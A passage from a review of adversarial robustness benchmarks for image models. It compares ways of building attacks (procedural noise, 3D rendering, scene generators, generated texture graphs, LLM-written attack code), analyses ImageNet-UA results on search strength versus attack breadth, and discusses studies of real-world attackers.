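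Co and colleagues kept the number of settings low because they assumed an attacker with only black-box access. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier tries to pick the most promising settings to test next. This improved query efficiency by up to 52.4% over random search. Their attack achieved 81.3% of the performance of the best existing black-box method with 3.2% of the queries. A single noise pattern could also cause errors on at least 40% of images across four robust classifiers.

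The Gabor attack in ImageNet-UA uses the same type of noise but gives the attacker far more freedom, because PGD can adjust a whole grid of values. The attacks by Co and colleagues have small perturbation sets that largely overlap with the L∞ set. Their noise is added to the pixel values, so if it changes no value by more than ε, an L∞ attack with budget ε could produce the same image. A model that resisted every L∞ change of that size would therefore resist the noise too.

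The noise is still useful for exposing defences that only appear to resist such changes. Co and colleagues tested ensemble adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made for other models, and found that it did not greatly reduce the effect of the noise. Each further attack of this type needs another noise function and sensible settings. Two noise functions are few compared with the thousands of texture graphs in artists' libraries.

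### Changing a three-dimensional scene

An attacker who controls a three-dimensional scene can change much more than colours and patterns. *RenderBender* covers 28 works, of which it classes 24 as attacks, and counts the parts of the scene that they change:

| Part of the scene | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Texture of an object | 15 |
| Shape of an object | 7 |
| Position or pose | 5 |
| Lighting | 2 |
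| Camera or other sensor | 1 |

Some of the works change more than one part. The number of attacks that use differentiable rendering is slightly lower than 24, because the 24 works include two general papers from 2016, three years before the first such attacks.

The calculation for altering an object's shape resembles that for a texture graph but has more stages. The attacker computes how the loss changes with the image, how the image changes with the direction each small face of the object points, and how those directions change with the positions of the faces' corners. Multiplying these three rates of change shows which way to move each corner.

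Changing an object's pose, shape or lighting produces new kinds of attack, some of which have large effects. In 2019 a team led by Michael Alcorn rotated and moved objects that the classifier Inception-v3 recognised in their usual poses. Inception-v3 misclassified the objects in 97% of the possible poses.

Each attack still takes considerable work. Someone has to obtain or build the objects, keep altered shapes physically possible and place them in a believable scene. Many differentiable renderers lack simulation features, so several teams tested their results in other software, such as driving simulators and game engines. Lighting attacks are rare because few tools can control light realistically across a whole scene. The 24 works are separate projects with different targets, so combining them into one benchmark would require much of the standardising that Kaufmann and colleagues did for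 ImageNet-UA.

### Searching programs that draw whole scenes

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, avoid two of these difficulties. They don't need gradients through the renderer, and they don't start from a photograph. Instead, a program called a procedural generator draws a complete scene from a list of settings and supplies the correct answer. The attacker searches for the settings u that cause the largest error:

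W = max over u in [0, 1]ᵈ of ℓ(u)

where d is the number of settings and ℓ(u) is the model's error on the resulting scene. The perturbation set contains every scene the program can draw, and there is no original image to stay close to.

Nugent and Deng wrote four generators, for tasks other than classification. They tested small networks trained on these scenes as well as large published models that had never seen them. These are the results for the large models:

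| Task | Settings | Scenes per second | Model | Median error | Worst error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the slope of a surface at each pixel | 25 | 8,700 | MoGe-2 | 18.9° | 69.8° |
| Mark the pixels of a chair, simple scenes | 13 | 870 | SAM 3 | 0.0017 | 2.98 |
| Mark the pixels of a chair, up to eight objects | 69 | 350 | SAM 3 | 0.0029 | 0.79 |
| Locate a person's joints | 49 | 320 | SAM 3D Body | 68 mm | 1,020 mm |

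The chair errors are average cross-entropy per pixel. SAM 3's worst errors were above 0.69, the score of a model that gives every pixel a 50% chance of belonging to a chair. The MoGe-2 errors come from a higher-resolution version of the scenes, which is closer to its normal input. Unfamiliar images probably explain part of the errors, especially for MoGe-2, whose median error was already large.

Nugent and Deng tested the small networks much more thoroughly. For each task, they ran six search methods on each of 25 networks, with a million scenes per search, for a total of 150 million scenes. They then tried the worst scenes found for each network on all the other networks.

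Random sampling missed most of the serious failures. On the more complex chair task, a million random scenes produced a worst error of 0.028 for ordinarily trained networks. A method called CMA-ES, which gradually shifts its sampling towards settings that cause large errors, found an error of 1.91 with the same number of scenes. But CMA-ES found the worst scene for only 45 of the 100 networks, and three other methods found it for the rest, so no single search was enough, as in the experiments of Sheatsley and colleagues.

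Nugent and Deng also trained networks on difficult scenes that CMA-ES found during training. These networks' worst errors were on average 2.11 times smaller than those of networks trained on random scenes. But 2 of 15 training runs on the surface task left errors above 40°, compared with a median of 24.5°.

The generators reuse a lot of existing material, including recorded human movements, a digital model of the human body and furniture from the Infinigen library. Nugent and Deng still had to make sure that every scene had a recognisable answer. For example, they excluded scenes that show only a chair's legs, because nobody could tell whether the legs belong to a chair or a table.

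Nugent and Deng also had to redesign the generators to make them searchable. In the first version, a scrambling formula computed an object's colour from its position and other settings, so moving a chair slightly could change it to any colour. On the simple chair task, searching against each adversarially trained network found an average worst error of 1.13. Including scenes found while attacking other networks raised it to 3.11. After they separated colour from position, the two figures were 1.77 and 2.16. The first design had kept the search from finding failures, much as a step without a useful gradient would in a hand-built attack. Avoiding gradients therefore removes one programming task, but someone must still design how the settings affect the picture.

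### Generating new texture graphs

The supply of texture graphs is limited. Guerrero, Hašan and colleagues (2022) put the largest libraries at between 1,500 and 5,000 materials. They built *MatFormer*, the first model that generates new graphs, and trained it on 2,816 existing ones. It chooses the nodes first, then their parameters and finally the connections. At each stage it rules out invalid choices, such as connecting two nodes to the same input. They released a thousand generated graphs, about six times the number of attacks in RenderAttack.

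Later systems let the user ask for a particular material. *Generating Procedural Materials from Text or Image Prompts* (2023) extended MatFormer to accept text or image prompts. *VLMaterial* (2025) writes graphs for Blender, a free graphics program, using a model that handles both images and text. DiffMat handles graphs from Adobe's software, so the Blender graphs would need a different translator.

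In *MultiMat* (Belouadi, Boubekeur and Kaiser, 2025), a model builds a graph one node at a time, and graphics software shows it the resulting picture before it adds the next node. If a node causes an error, the system discards it and tries again. If the errors continue, it removes the last two nodes, then four, then eight. The two versions of MultiMat discarded about 9% and 15% of the nodes they generated. Both were trained on 6,878 graphs, which included node types that earlier systems could not handle.

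They also used DiffMat to adjust the generated graphs by gradient descent, making each material look more like a rendered image of a target material. An attack could use the same gradients, so there is no obvious technical barrier to making attacks from generated graphs, but nobody appears to have published such an attack. MatFormer and MultiMat are design tools for tasks such as completing an artist's unfinished graph.

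It is also unclear how much variety generated graphs would add. Belouadi and colleagues found little copying, since no unbroken stretch of a training graph made up more than about 4% of a generated one. But one of their main quality measures is how closely the generated textures resemble the training library as a whole. A system that does well on this measure produces more of the familiar wood, stone and metal, and perhaps few new ways to alter a photograph. Licensing may be another obstacle. Belouadi and colleagues left out the graphs users share in Adobe's community collection because its licence restricts such use.

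Image generators could supply variety without any graphs. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let a written description define which images are allowed. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, creates an image to match the description. At some steps, their system quickly predicts the finished picture, runs the target classifier on that prediction and adjusts the unfinished image to make an error more likely. It also limits how much the result can differ from the picture the model would otherwise have produced.

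With this method, creating a new perturbation set only requires writing a new sentence, and the same approach can produce three-dimensional objects. But nobody can say exactly which pictures match a sentence. Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and reduce it by using broader categories in their evaluation. The problem is still similar to the one Kaufmann and colleagues raised in objecting to earlier attacks with generative models.

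### Attack code written by AI

AI systems can also write attacks. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write attacks that need only the target classifier's final answer. The system produced 20 generations of ten candidate programs. It tested each program on eight CIFAR-10 images, kept those that fooled the classifier with the smallest L2 changes, and asked GPT-3.5 to combine or modify them.

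They then tested the best program on 1,000 images, counting an attack as successful if the L2 change was below 0.5:

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |

The generated attack was best with 10,000 queries but almost useless with 5,000. Each candidate program could use up to 8,000 queries during development, so selection favoured those that work well with about that many. The winning program moves a misclassified image towards the original and adds random noise, much as the Boundary Attack does.

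Guo and colleagues estimate that designing such an attack takes one to two months by hand and one to two days with their system. Few such estimates have been published, but this one covers designing a search method, not a new kind of change. People also supplied the surrounding program, so GPT-3.5 wrote only the function that proposes the next image.

*Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (Kang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes ACraft, which uses a language model to generate attacks on image classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples each. A controller trained by reinforcement learning decides whether the language model should invent an attack, refine one or combine several. On photographs of birds, the resulting attack reduced accuracy by about 70% on the original classes and 45% on new ones, more than the hand-designed attacks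 in the comparison. Prompting the language model once, without feedback, had produced weaker attacks than PGD. But ACraft adds harmful examples to the training data, so its attacks don't belong in a benchmark that alters only test inputs.

Other projects use language models to choose what to test. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o picks the corruptions that suit a given field from a fixed list, by majority vote over ten runs. This leaves the designer with less to decide, but it cannot add new corruptions to the list. *Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) comes closer to finding new weaknesses, using a language model to guide an evolutionary search for things in a picture that make vision-language models fail.

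No one appears to have published a collection of many new perturbation sets for images that an AI system designed, made differentiable and tuned. Current models are far better programmers than GPT-3.5, and agents can already write working attacks on published defences, so this is probably more because researchers haven't tried it than because the models couldn't do it.

The following table compares these approaches with building attacks by hand and converting artists' textures:

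| Route | Human effort per attack | Number obtained | Kind of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building by hand (ImageNet-UA) | high: design, programming and tuning | 18 new | new kinds of change |
| Converting texture graphs (RenderAttack) | low for translation; selection and calibration remain | 160 | many textures, with an unknown amount of overlap |
| Recombining parts of attacks | almost none once the parts exist | 576, of which 568 new | new searches under three familiar norms |
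| Procedural noise | low: choose a noise function and its settings | 2 | new patterns, largely within existing L∞ sets |
| Differentiable 3D rendering | high: objects, scenes and realistic limits | 24 works, in separate projects | new kinds of change, such as pose, shape and lighting |
| Programs that draw scenes | high: every scene must be solvable and the settings searchable | 4 generators | varied scenes within each task |
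| Generated texture graphs | low for the graph; selection and calibration remain | 1,000 graphs released, no known attacks | probably new arrangements of familiar nodes |
| Images defined by a description | low: write a sentence, then check the images | no fixed limit | very broad, with unclear boundaries |
| AI-written attack code (L-AutoDA) | low: prompts and a test program, then one to two days | 200 candidates, one chosen for full testing | new searches under the L2 norm |

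## Do more kinds of attack reveal what stronger attacks miss?

A benchmark builder can add new kinds of change or search more thoroughly within the kinds already included. New kinds can expose failures that no search of an L∞ set would find, but adding Snow reveals little if the search can't find the snowflakes that fool the model. People disagree about whether missing kinds of change or weak searches distort results more. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-UA, which offers support for both views.

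### Training harder against one kind of change

In the early ImageNet-UA study, Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks at various budgets, using 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then ran all eight attacks on every model and summarised the results as mean Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] / 6

Each UAR compares a model with ones trained against that attack, as described earlier. For Gabor, the trained models' best accuracies at the six distortion sizes add up to 369, so a model whose own accuracies add up to 180 has a UAR of about 49. The mUAR leaves out L∞ and L2 because defences commonly train against them. These are some of the results, with L∞ budgets out of 255:

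| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L∞ score (UAR) | L2 score (UAR) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the L∞ training budget from 8 to 32 increased the L∞ score from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 11%, which explains only part of the 25% drop in mUAR. A developer who looked only at the L∞ score would have chosen the larger budget and made the model weaker against other changes. A more thorough L∞ search would probably not have revealed this weakness, because plain PGD already works well on adversarially trained models.

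However, the L2 score fell even more steeply than mUAR, from 72.0 to 41.9, so adding the familiar L2 attack would have exposed the problem without fog or snow attacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence for testing more than one kind of attack, but weaker evidence for testing eight or eighteen.

An older example makes a better case for unfamiliar attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the defence that Mądry and colleagues had built for handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it with L∞ attacks. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across each digit at a random angle, without using gradients or any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. A second attack, which changed only background pixels, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. People could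 still read the digits after either attack. Digits are much simpler than photographs, but here a crude attack of a new kind quickly exposed a weakness that many attempts at a stronger L∞ attack had missed.

Some defences also improve robustness in ways that an L∞ test barely detects. AugMix, which trains a model on random mixtures of simple image alterations with no adversarial search, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 but its L∞ score only from 2.7 to 6.1. By contrast, training against L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as L2 training alone and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

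### Rankings on the 2023 benchmark

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA also ranks some models differently from an L∞ test. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models with similar accuracy on unaltered photographs, one trained against L∞ changes and the other against L2 changes. The L∞-trained model did better under an L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 (38.9% versus 34.1%), but the L2-trained model had the higher UA2 (13.9 versus 10.0). They therefore recommend L2 training as the baseline for unforeseen robustness.

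This reversal comes from one attack, JPEG, under which the L2-trained model kept 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained model 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the two models averaged 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively. JPEG is probably the core attack most like an ordinary pixel attack, since the undefended models in the main results that had 0% accuracy under L∞ also had 0% under JPEG. As in the 2019 results, the disagreement between the two scores may mostly reflect a difference between L∞ and L2.

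Larger models provide evidence that is harder to explain this way. Three of them have quite different strengths:

| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ViT-base, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 39.1 | 26.3 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 16.1 | 8.1 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 4.0 | 27.1 |
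| Gabor | 29.9 | 23.1 | 19.5 |
| **UA2** | **27.7** | **19.2** | **25.8** |
| L∞ (PGD, 4/255) | 15.3 | 0.0 | 57.1 |

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern image classifier trained without attacks, had no L∞ robustness but a UA2 of 19.2. That is higher than the UA2 of either adversarially trained ResNet-50, although ConvNeXt-V2-large is a much larger network, so the comparison is uneven. It also beat the L∞-trained ViT-base on Elastic by 13 points. Someone who tested it only with L∞ attacks could conclude that it has no robustness to any attack.

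The L∞ score is still informative. Among adversarially trained models, those with higher L∞ accuracy tended to have a higher UA2. The original ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 9.7 after standard training, while an L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base of the same size scored 22.3. L∞ training therefore seems to be a good way to improve unforeseen robustness. Better pretraining and design also helped. At 198 million parameters, the second version of ConvNeXt scored 19.1 and the first scored 10.6.

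### Defences that aim beyond Lp attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested training methods that might generalise better. On CIFAR-10, they combined L∞ training with PixMix, which blends training images with complex pictures such as fractals. Adding PixMix raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 at a training budget of 4/255, and from 41.4 to 47.4 at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose by two to three points. PixMix without adversarial training scored only 15.0, though on a smaller network.

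Another method, Meta Noise Generation, learns to produce training noise that makes a model resist several Lp attacks at once, and it scored 51.1. The paper's text compares this with 21.4 for "the best" Lp-trained model, but its results include an L∞-trained model at 39.8, so the gain is about 11 points rather than 30. Plain L∞ training did just as well, scoring 51.5, when it used a set of generated images a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10.

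Perceptual adversarial training limits how different an attacked image can look to a person from the original, as estimated from a classifier's internal activations. On 100 ImageNet classes it scored 26.2, compared with 25.0 for the best L2-trained model in the full results (the main text gives the baseline as 22.6). Adding a penalty that keeps the network's high-level features stable raised the score to 29.5.

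These gains show that methods other than standard Lp training can improve UA2. An Lp test might have detected the improvement too, but the comparisons don't report L∞ or L2 accuracy for the new models. If PixMix raised L∞ accuracy by several points as well, a developer using a conventional benchmark would also have chosen it.

### The same effects with and without a search

The effects in ImageNet-UA give very different results depending on whether anyone optimises them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested several ResNet-50 models with random versions of the eight core attacks, then with optimised versions. They compared both with ImageNet-C, where a lower error is better:

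| Training | Accuracy, random versions | ImageNet-C error | Accuracy, optimised versions (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| L∞ | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |
| L2 | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |

The adversarially trained models were the worst on random versions and on ImageNet-C, but the best on optimised versions. The random and optimised versions used the same kinds of change, so the search alone reversed the order. A benchmark that applied hundreds of visual effects at random would measure something close to ImageNet-C, however unusual the effects looked.

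The quality of the search also affects how many failures a benchmark finds. In the comparison mentioned earlier, accuracy was 74.1% with random search and 7.2% with gradients. With random search, a benchmark of eight new kinds of change would have missed nearly all the failures those changes can cause. The difference of 67 points is much larger than the gap between any two models in the main ImageNet-UA results. This is a strong reason to get the search right before adding more attacks. It is still an open question how many failures a better search than plain PGD would find.

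### Does DINOv2 really lead?

DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, achieved the highest UA2 in the 2023 study. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under the L∞ attack, which was surprising for a model with no adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues checked the L∞ result with AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, and ran the same test on an L∞-trained ResNet-50:

| Search | DINOv2, ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | DINOv2, 100 classes, 8/255 | ResNet-50, 100 classes, 8/255 |
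|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 15.3 | 38.9 | 37.7 | 15.7 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 0.8 | 37.9 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| Both APGD attacks | 0.0 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 13.6 |

DINOv2 had no L∞ robustness, but a benchmark based on plain PGD would have wrongly ranked it above the ResNet-50 on the 100-class task. It appeared more than twice as robust as the ResNet-50 under PGD, equally robust under the first APGD attack, and far less robust once the second was added.

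When the PGD budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, DINOv2's accuracy on full ImageNet fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. A fourfold budget gives the attacker far more images to choose from, so DINOv2's small drop already suggested that the search was stuck. Gilmer and colleagues describe a more extreme sign of the same problem, which they call hardness inversion, where a defence appears more robust against an attacker with strictly more freedom.

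The attacks behind DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7 also use plain PGD, so its lead could be an artefact of weak search. DINOv2's accuracies over the eight attacks total 15.3 points more than those of the L∞-trained ViT-base. If a stronger search reduced DINOv2's JPEG accuracy alone from 14.3% to zero, its UA2 would drop to 25.9, only 0.1 above the ViT-base. This is quite likely, because other models without L∞ robustness have no JPEG robustness either. A stronger search would probably lower the ViT-base's scores too, but adversarially trained models tend to lose less. On ImageNet, for example, the ResNet-50 lost 5.1 points when DINOv2 lost all 15.3.

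There are also reasons to think that much of DINOv2's score is real. Its results on Elastic, Wood and Pixel are within about five points of those of ConvNeXt-V2-large, a model that PGD easily defeated under L∞. Its biggest advantage is on Kaleidoscope, which covers the image with coloured polygons and can do great damage with almost no search. In a separate test with random polygons, an L∞-trained Swin model kept only 10.2% accuracy, while a small ConvNeXt-V2 kept 60.7%. DINOv2 may therefore be better at recognising objects behind polygons. But the small ConvNeXt-V2 fell to 3.5% once PGD optimised the polygons, so a model that tolerates random polygons can still fail against optimised ones.

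If DINOv2 keeps its lead under a stronger search, the corrected L∞ result will strengthen the case for more kinds of attack, because the same model would rank at the bottom of an L∞ test and at the top of a broader one. If the lead disappears, the broader benchmark's eight attacks were too weak to rank the model correctly, like those in the earlier L∞ test.

### One search method for 160 attacks

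A larger collection of attacks doesn't correct this kind of mistake. Let rᵢ be a model's true accuracy under attack i, and gᵢ the extra accuracy that it appears to have because the search missed some adversarial examples. The average measured score over n attacks is

score = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ + (1/n) · Σ gᵢ

The second term, the average search error, can't be negative, because a search can miss failures but can't create them. Adding attacks makes the score depend less on any one attack, but it doesn't shrink the search error if the same weakness in the search affects them all. Suppose model A has a true average of 10% and an average search error of 15 points, while model B has a true average of 20% and an error of 2 points. Model A scores 25% and model B scores 22%, so A scores higher despite its lower true average, whether the benchmark has eight such attacks or 160.

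In their abstract, Hazra and colleagues don't name the optimiser they used for RenderAttack's 160 attacks or describe how they tuned it. The DINOv2 result shows that even carefully chosen settings can fail on a particular model. The safe number of steps or the right loss may depend on the model as well as the attack, and a benchmark with 160 attacks and 50 models has 8,000 combinations to check. Kang and colleagues found only minor differences between 50 and 200 steps in their 2019 results, but a stuck search will also give the same answer after more steps, so adding steps isn't a sufficient check.

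Textures and scenes may be harder to search than pixels. Venkatesh and colleagues combined PGD with CMA-ES, which Nugent and Deng later used to search scenes. The combination outperformed existing methods at finding both adversarial patches and harmful settings for an object's pose, lighting and materials.

Recent work reduces the compute needed for a stronger search but has not yet shown how such a search would change UA2. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) developed a version of APGD that starts with cross-entropy, switches to the DLR loss and needs no target classes. It is almost as effective as targeted APGD and takes much less computation. At 100 steps per search, covering 160 attacks would take 16,000 steps per image instead of 144,000 with nine targets. They designed it for pixel attacks, so its advantage would still need to be tested on latent variables.

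Those who favour stronger attacks can also point to the field's history of false claims of robustness. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that work on language models may repeat it. A broad benchmark with a weak search could encourage more such claims, because a developer can raise the score by making gradients less useful to the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid defences that block gradients, but PGD gave misleading results on DINOv2 even though nobody intended this.

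### Would a real attacker do any of this?

Some critics think the dispute misses the point because real attackers don't limit themselves to small pixel changes or compute gradients. Gilmer and colleagues argued the first point in 2018, describing most defence papers as studying "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes too small to notice, and could not find a compelling one. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

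They also point out that an attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the L∞-trained version about 46%, so the L∞-trained model is the easier target for an attacker who can choose any photograph. Using more attacks or stronger ones would not reveal this, because they start from images the attacker didn't choose.

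Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, studied what attackers actually did. They collected about four million images from two Chinese social media platforms and found 4,353 illicit adverts that contained explicit pictures and had evaded at least one of four commercial or open-source detectors. About 36% evaded all four. The advertisers had used seven techniques, often in combination:

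| Technique | Share of the images | Closest attack in ImageNet-UA |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | 48.9% | Gabor |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% | Prison |
| Rotating | 24.9% | none |
| Blurring | 19.0% | Blur |
| Changing colours | 3.7% | HSV |
| Overlaying a texture, such as bricks | 3.0% | Wood |
| Making the picture transparent over another | 1.0% | Mix |

The matches in the last column are approximate, but ImageNet-UA resembles these images much more closely than an L∞ test does, which gives some practical reason to test many kinds of attack. The fit is still poor in places. Of the closest attacks, only Gabor and Wood count towards UA2, and rotation has no counterpart. Textures, which RenderAttack uses, were among the rarest techniques. More than 800 of the images combined at least three techniques, but ImageNet-UA applies one attack at a time.

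Yuan and colleagues found no images with nearly invisible changes that evaded all the detectors. To test their method, they made 200 such images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the method detected 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than gradient descent. The study covers only two platforms in one country, where strict rules on explicit content may have encouraged such adverts.

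Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reached a similar conclusion about security in general. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. In their phishing study, which NIST describes, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, most of them unlike anything in its training data. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on knowledge of the subject. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that researchers should include human effort in their estimates of cost.

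Later papers make the same argument about particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, whose models outsiders can't inspect or easily query. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that some were demonstrations by academics that criminals would have no clear reason to copy.

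One reply from defenders of robustness benchmarks is that the evidence about real attackers is incomplete. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They studied phishing samples on which the detector was uncertain, so they could have missed a well-optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong and never reached a human analyst. Yuan and colleagues' study of illicit adverts is more convincing on this point because they tested whether they would have noticed optimised images.

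An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most effective ones and repeats. Gradients are useful in a benchmark even if attackers don't use them, because they help find failures that a patient attacker might eventually discover by other means. This is a reason to use a strong search, but only over changes that attackers could plausibly make.

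Sophisticated attacks have also become cheaper. The studies of real attackers mostly describe events between 2018 and 2022, before an AI agent could break a published defence for a few dollars. If attackers choose the cheapest method, this drop in cost may change which attacks they use. However, those agents had the defence's code, which an outsider attacking a commercial service would usually lack. Kaufmann and colleagues found that images optimised against one model were much less effective against another. A small ConvNeXt-V2 kept 68% average accuracy under attacks made for a ResNet-50, compared with 75% under random versions of the attacks and 12% under attacks made for the ConvNeXt-V2 itself.

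Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of their paper, arguing that the number of errors a model makes matters less to its security than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them to other models. On this view, small pixel changes are a concern because a simple formula finds them reliably. Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic science that may help security later. This is a fair defence of studying L∞ attacks, but it doesn't justify treating an L∞ score as a measure of security.

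### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could compare breadth and strength directly by scoring the same models in four ways:

| | Plain PGD | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ and L2 attacks only | narrow and weak | narrow and strong |
| Eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA | broad and weak | broad and strong |

The models should include DINOv2, other large models with standard training, and a range of adversarially trained ones. The strong search would run both versions of APGD on each attack's latent variables, add a method that doesn't use gradients, and count an image as robust only if every search failed on it. With nine target classes and 100 steps per search, APGD would take 8,000 steps per image for the eight core attacks. This is about eleven times the 740 steps of the published benchmark, but it is feasible for 1,000 images.

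To judge the four scores fairly, the researchers could then test models on attacks that none of the scores used, such as the eleven reserve attacks in ImageNet-UA and the rotations, crops and combined edits that real attackers use. These attacks would need the same strong search, and people would have to confirm that the altered images were still recognisable. The best score would be the one that most accurately predicted how models ranked on these attacks.

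If the narrow, strong score predicted the ranking as well as the broad, strong one, the extra kinds of attack would add little beyond a second norm. If the broad, weak score predicted it better than the narrow, strong one, breadth would matter more than search. The broad score might also predict well only with a strong search, in which case each new attack would need its own careful tuning before it was worth including. No one appears to have published this comparison, although the attacks, the search methods and most of the models are public.

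## How many attacks are enough, and how different must they be?

A small benchmark can mislead even with a perfect search, because the ranking of models may depend on which attacks its builder happened to choose. The eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA are a sample of a larger population of possible attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues don't calculate how reliable this sample is, but publish the accuracies needed to do so.

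### Eight attacks as a sample

The two highest-scoring models in their main results are DINOv2 and a ViT-base trained against L∞ changes:

| Attack | DINOv2 | ViT-base, L∞-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | +38.1 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | +16.3 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | +10.4 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | +5.3 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | +3.9 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | −7.5 |
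| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | −12.9 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | −38.3 |
| **Mean** | **27.7** | **25.8** | **+1.9** |
| Standard deviation | 13.5 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| Standard error | 4.8 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

The standard deviation measures how much a column's figures vary between attacks. Dividing it by the square root of the number of attacks gives the standard error, which estimates how far the average of eight attacks typically falls from the average over the population. Both models faced the same attacks, so the last column is the best one for ranking them. DINOv2 leads by 1.9 points with a standard error of 7.9, and a 95% range for its true lead is about −17 to +21 points. Eight attacks are too few to tell which model is better, even if a weak search did not inflate DINOv2's score.

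Leaving out a single attack can change which model ranks higher. The ViT-base would lead by 3.3 points without Kaleidoscope, while DINOv2 would lead by 7.7 points without JPEG.

By a common rule of thumb, a lead is reliable if it is at least two standard errors. For a lead of 5 points, the number of attacks n must satisfy

2 · 22.5 / √n = 5

which gives n = 81. This is a rough estimate, because eight differences don't determine the standard deviation precisely. If the differences follow a bell curve, the answer could be anywhere from about 35 to 330.

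With 81 attacks, the benchmark would still miss a true lead of exactly 5 points about half the time, because the measured lead would fall short of two standard errors. Reducing this to one time in five takes about 160 independent attacks, which happens to be the number in RenderAttack.

Other pairs of models need fewer attacks:

| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Lead | Standard error | Attacks needed for a 5-point lead |
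|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ResNet-50, standard training | 26.2 | 4.3 | 24 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-base, L∞-trained | 1.9 | 7.9 | 81 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 3.9 | 4.2 | 23 |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5 |

The ViT-base and the ConvNeXt-base were trained similarly and have similar strengths, so a few attacks are enough to compare them. DINOv2 and the ViT-base fail on different attacks, so comparing them takes many more. Eight attacks easily show that DINOv2 is more robust than an undefended ResNet-50. They don't establish that L2 training beats L∞ training, although the 2019 results also support that conclusion.

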